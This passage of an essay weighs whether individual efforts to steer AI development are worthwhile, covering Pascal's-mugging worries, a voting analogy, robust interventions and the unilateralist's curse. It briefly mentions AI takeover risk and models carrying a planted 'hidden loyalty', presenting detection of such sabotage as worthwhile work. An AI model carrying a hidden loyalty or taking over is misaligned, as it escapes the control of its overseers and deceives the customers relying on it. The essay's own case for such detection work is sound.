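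But the case for steering doesn't depend on the value of the distant future. The 800,000 lives in the earlier example all belong to people alive today, and in Thorstad's model, removing this century's risk is still worth a century of human life. His criticism undermines the claim that AI risk matters thousands of times more than everything else, but there are good reasons to work on it anyway.

A related worry is that a tiny probability of a vast benefit can justify anything. Suppose a stranger promises to save 10³⁰ lives with magic if you hand over your wallet. If you think there is a one in 10²⁰ chance that he is telling the truth, the expected benefit is 10 billion lives. Almost everyone would keep the wallet, and many philosophers take this as a reason to distrust expected values when the probabilities are tiny.

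One person's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe may also be tiny. In the example with 10,000 newcomers, each lowers the risk by one ten-millionth. But a voter in a closely contested American state has a similar chance of deciding a presidential election, and we don't think voters are being tricked. Together, the newcomers would lower the risk by one in a thousand, and the danger may be far from remote, since even MacAskill's range for an AI takeover starts at about 1%. Neither is true in the case of the stranger with the magic. The comparison with voting fails only if the whole group's chance of success is also tiny, or if nobody can tell whether the group is raising or lowering the risk.

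### Attempts that survive these doubts

The safest attempts have benefits that people can see soon and don't depend on one theory of how AI will develop. When engineers fix security flaws in a browser or sandbox, they protect people from ordinary criminals even if superintelligence never arrives. Our ignorance of long-term effects is also less of a problem for such work, because at least part of its value comes from effects we can check.

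Trying to steer AI is more worthwhile if partial success is still useful. Karnofsky gives the example of ten AI companies with similar models. If nine protect their models' weights from theft, a spy can still steal the tenth company's, so the nine have achieved little. But if only three can prove that nobody has planted a hidden loyalty in their models, customers have three systems they can trust. Work on detecting this kind of sabotage is therefore worth doing even when most companies neglect it.

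Dai considers it robustly positive to inform governments and the public about AI risk, and to look for important arguments that nobody has considered. Better information improves most decisions, whichever side turns out to be right about AI. Still, "robustly" is too strong, because some people who read earlier warnings about advanced AI went on to build it. An independent evaluator can reduce that danger by publishing what went wrong in a model's training but giving the technical details only to people who can fix the problem.

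Rules that expire, pauses with a fixed end and limits that regulators can adjust need less certainty to justify than permanent measures, for the reasons Collingridge gave. They also produce evidence. If OpenAI and Anthropic published what their researchers learned during the delays of 2026, others could judge whether a longer delay would be worthwhile.

Some attempts need a much stronger case than others. Starting another frontier company, concentrating AI in one national project or sabotaging a rival's data centre could each cause enormous, irreversible harm. The people who attempt them are also likely to be those who most overestimate the benefits. Suppose ten groups independently consider the same harmful plan, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly believing that it would help. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A group that is alone in favouring such a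 plan should ask why the others declined, and should usually decline too.
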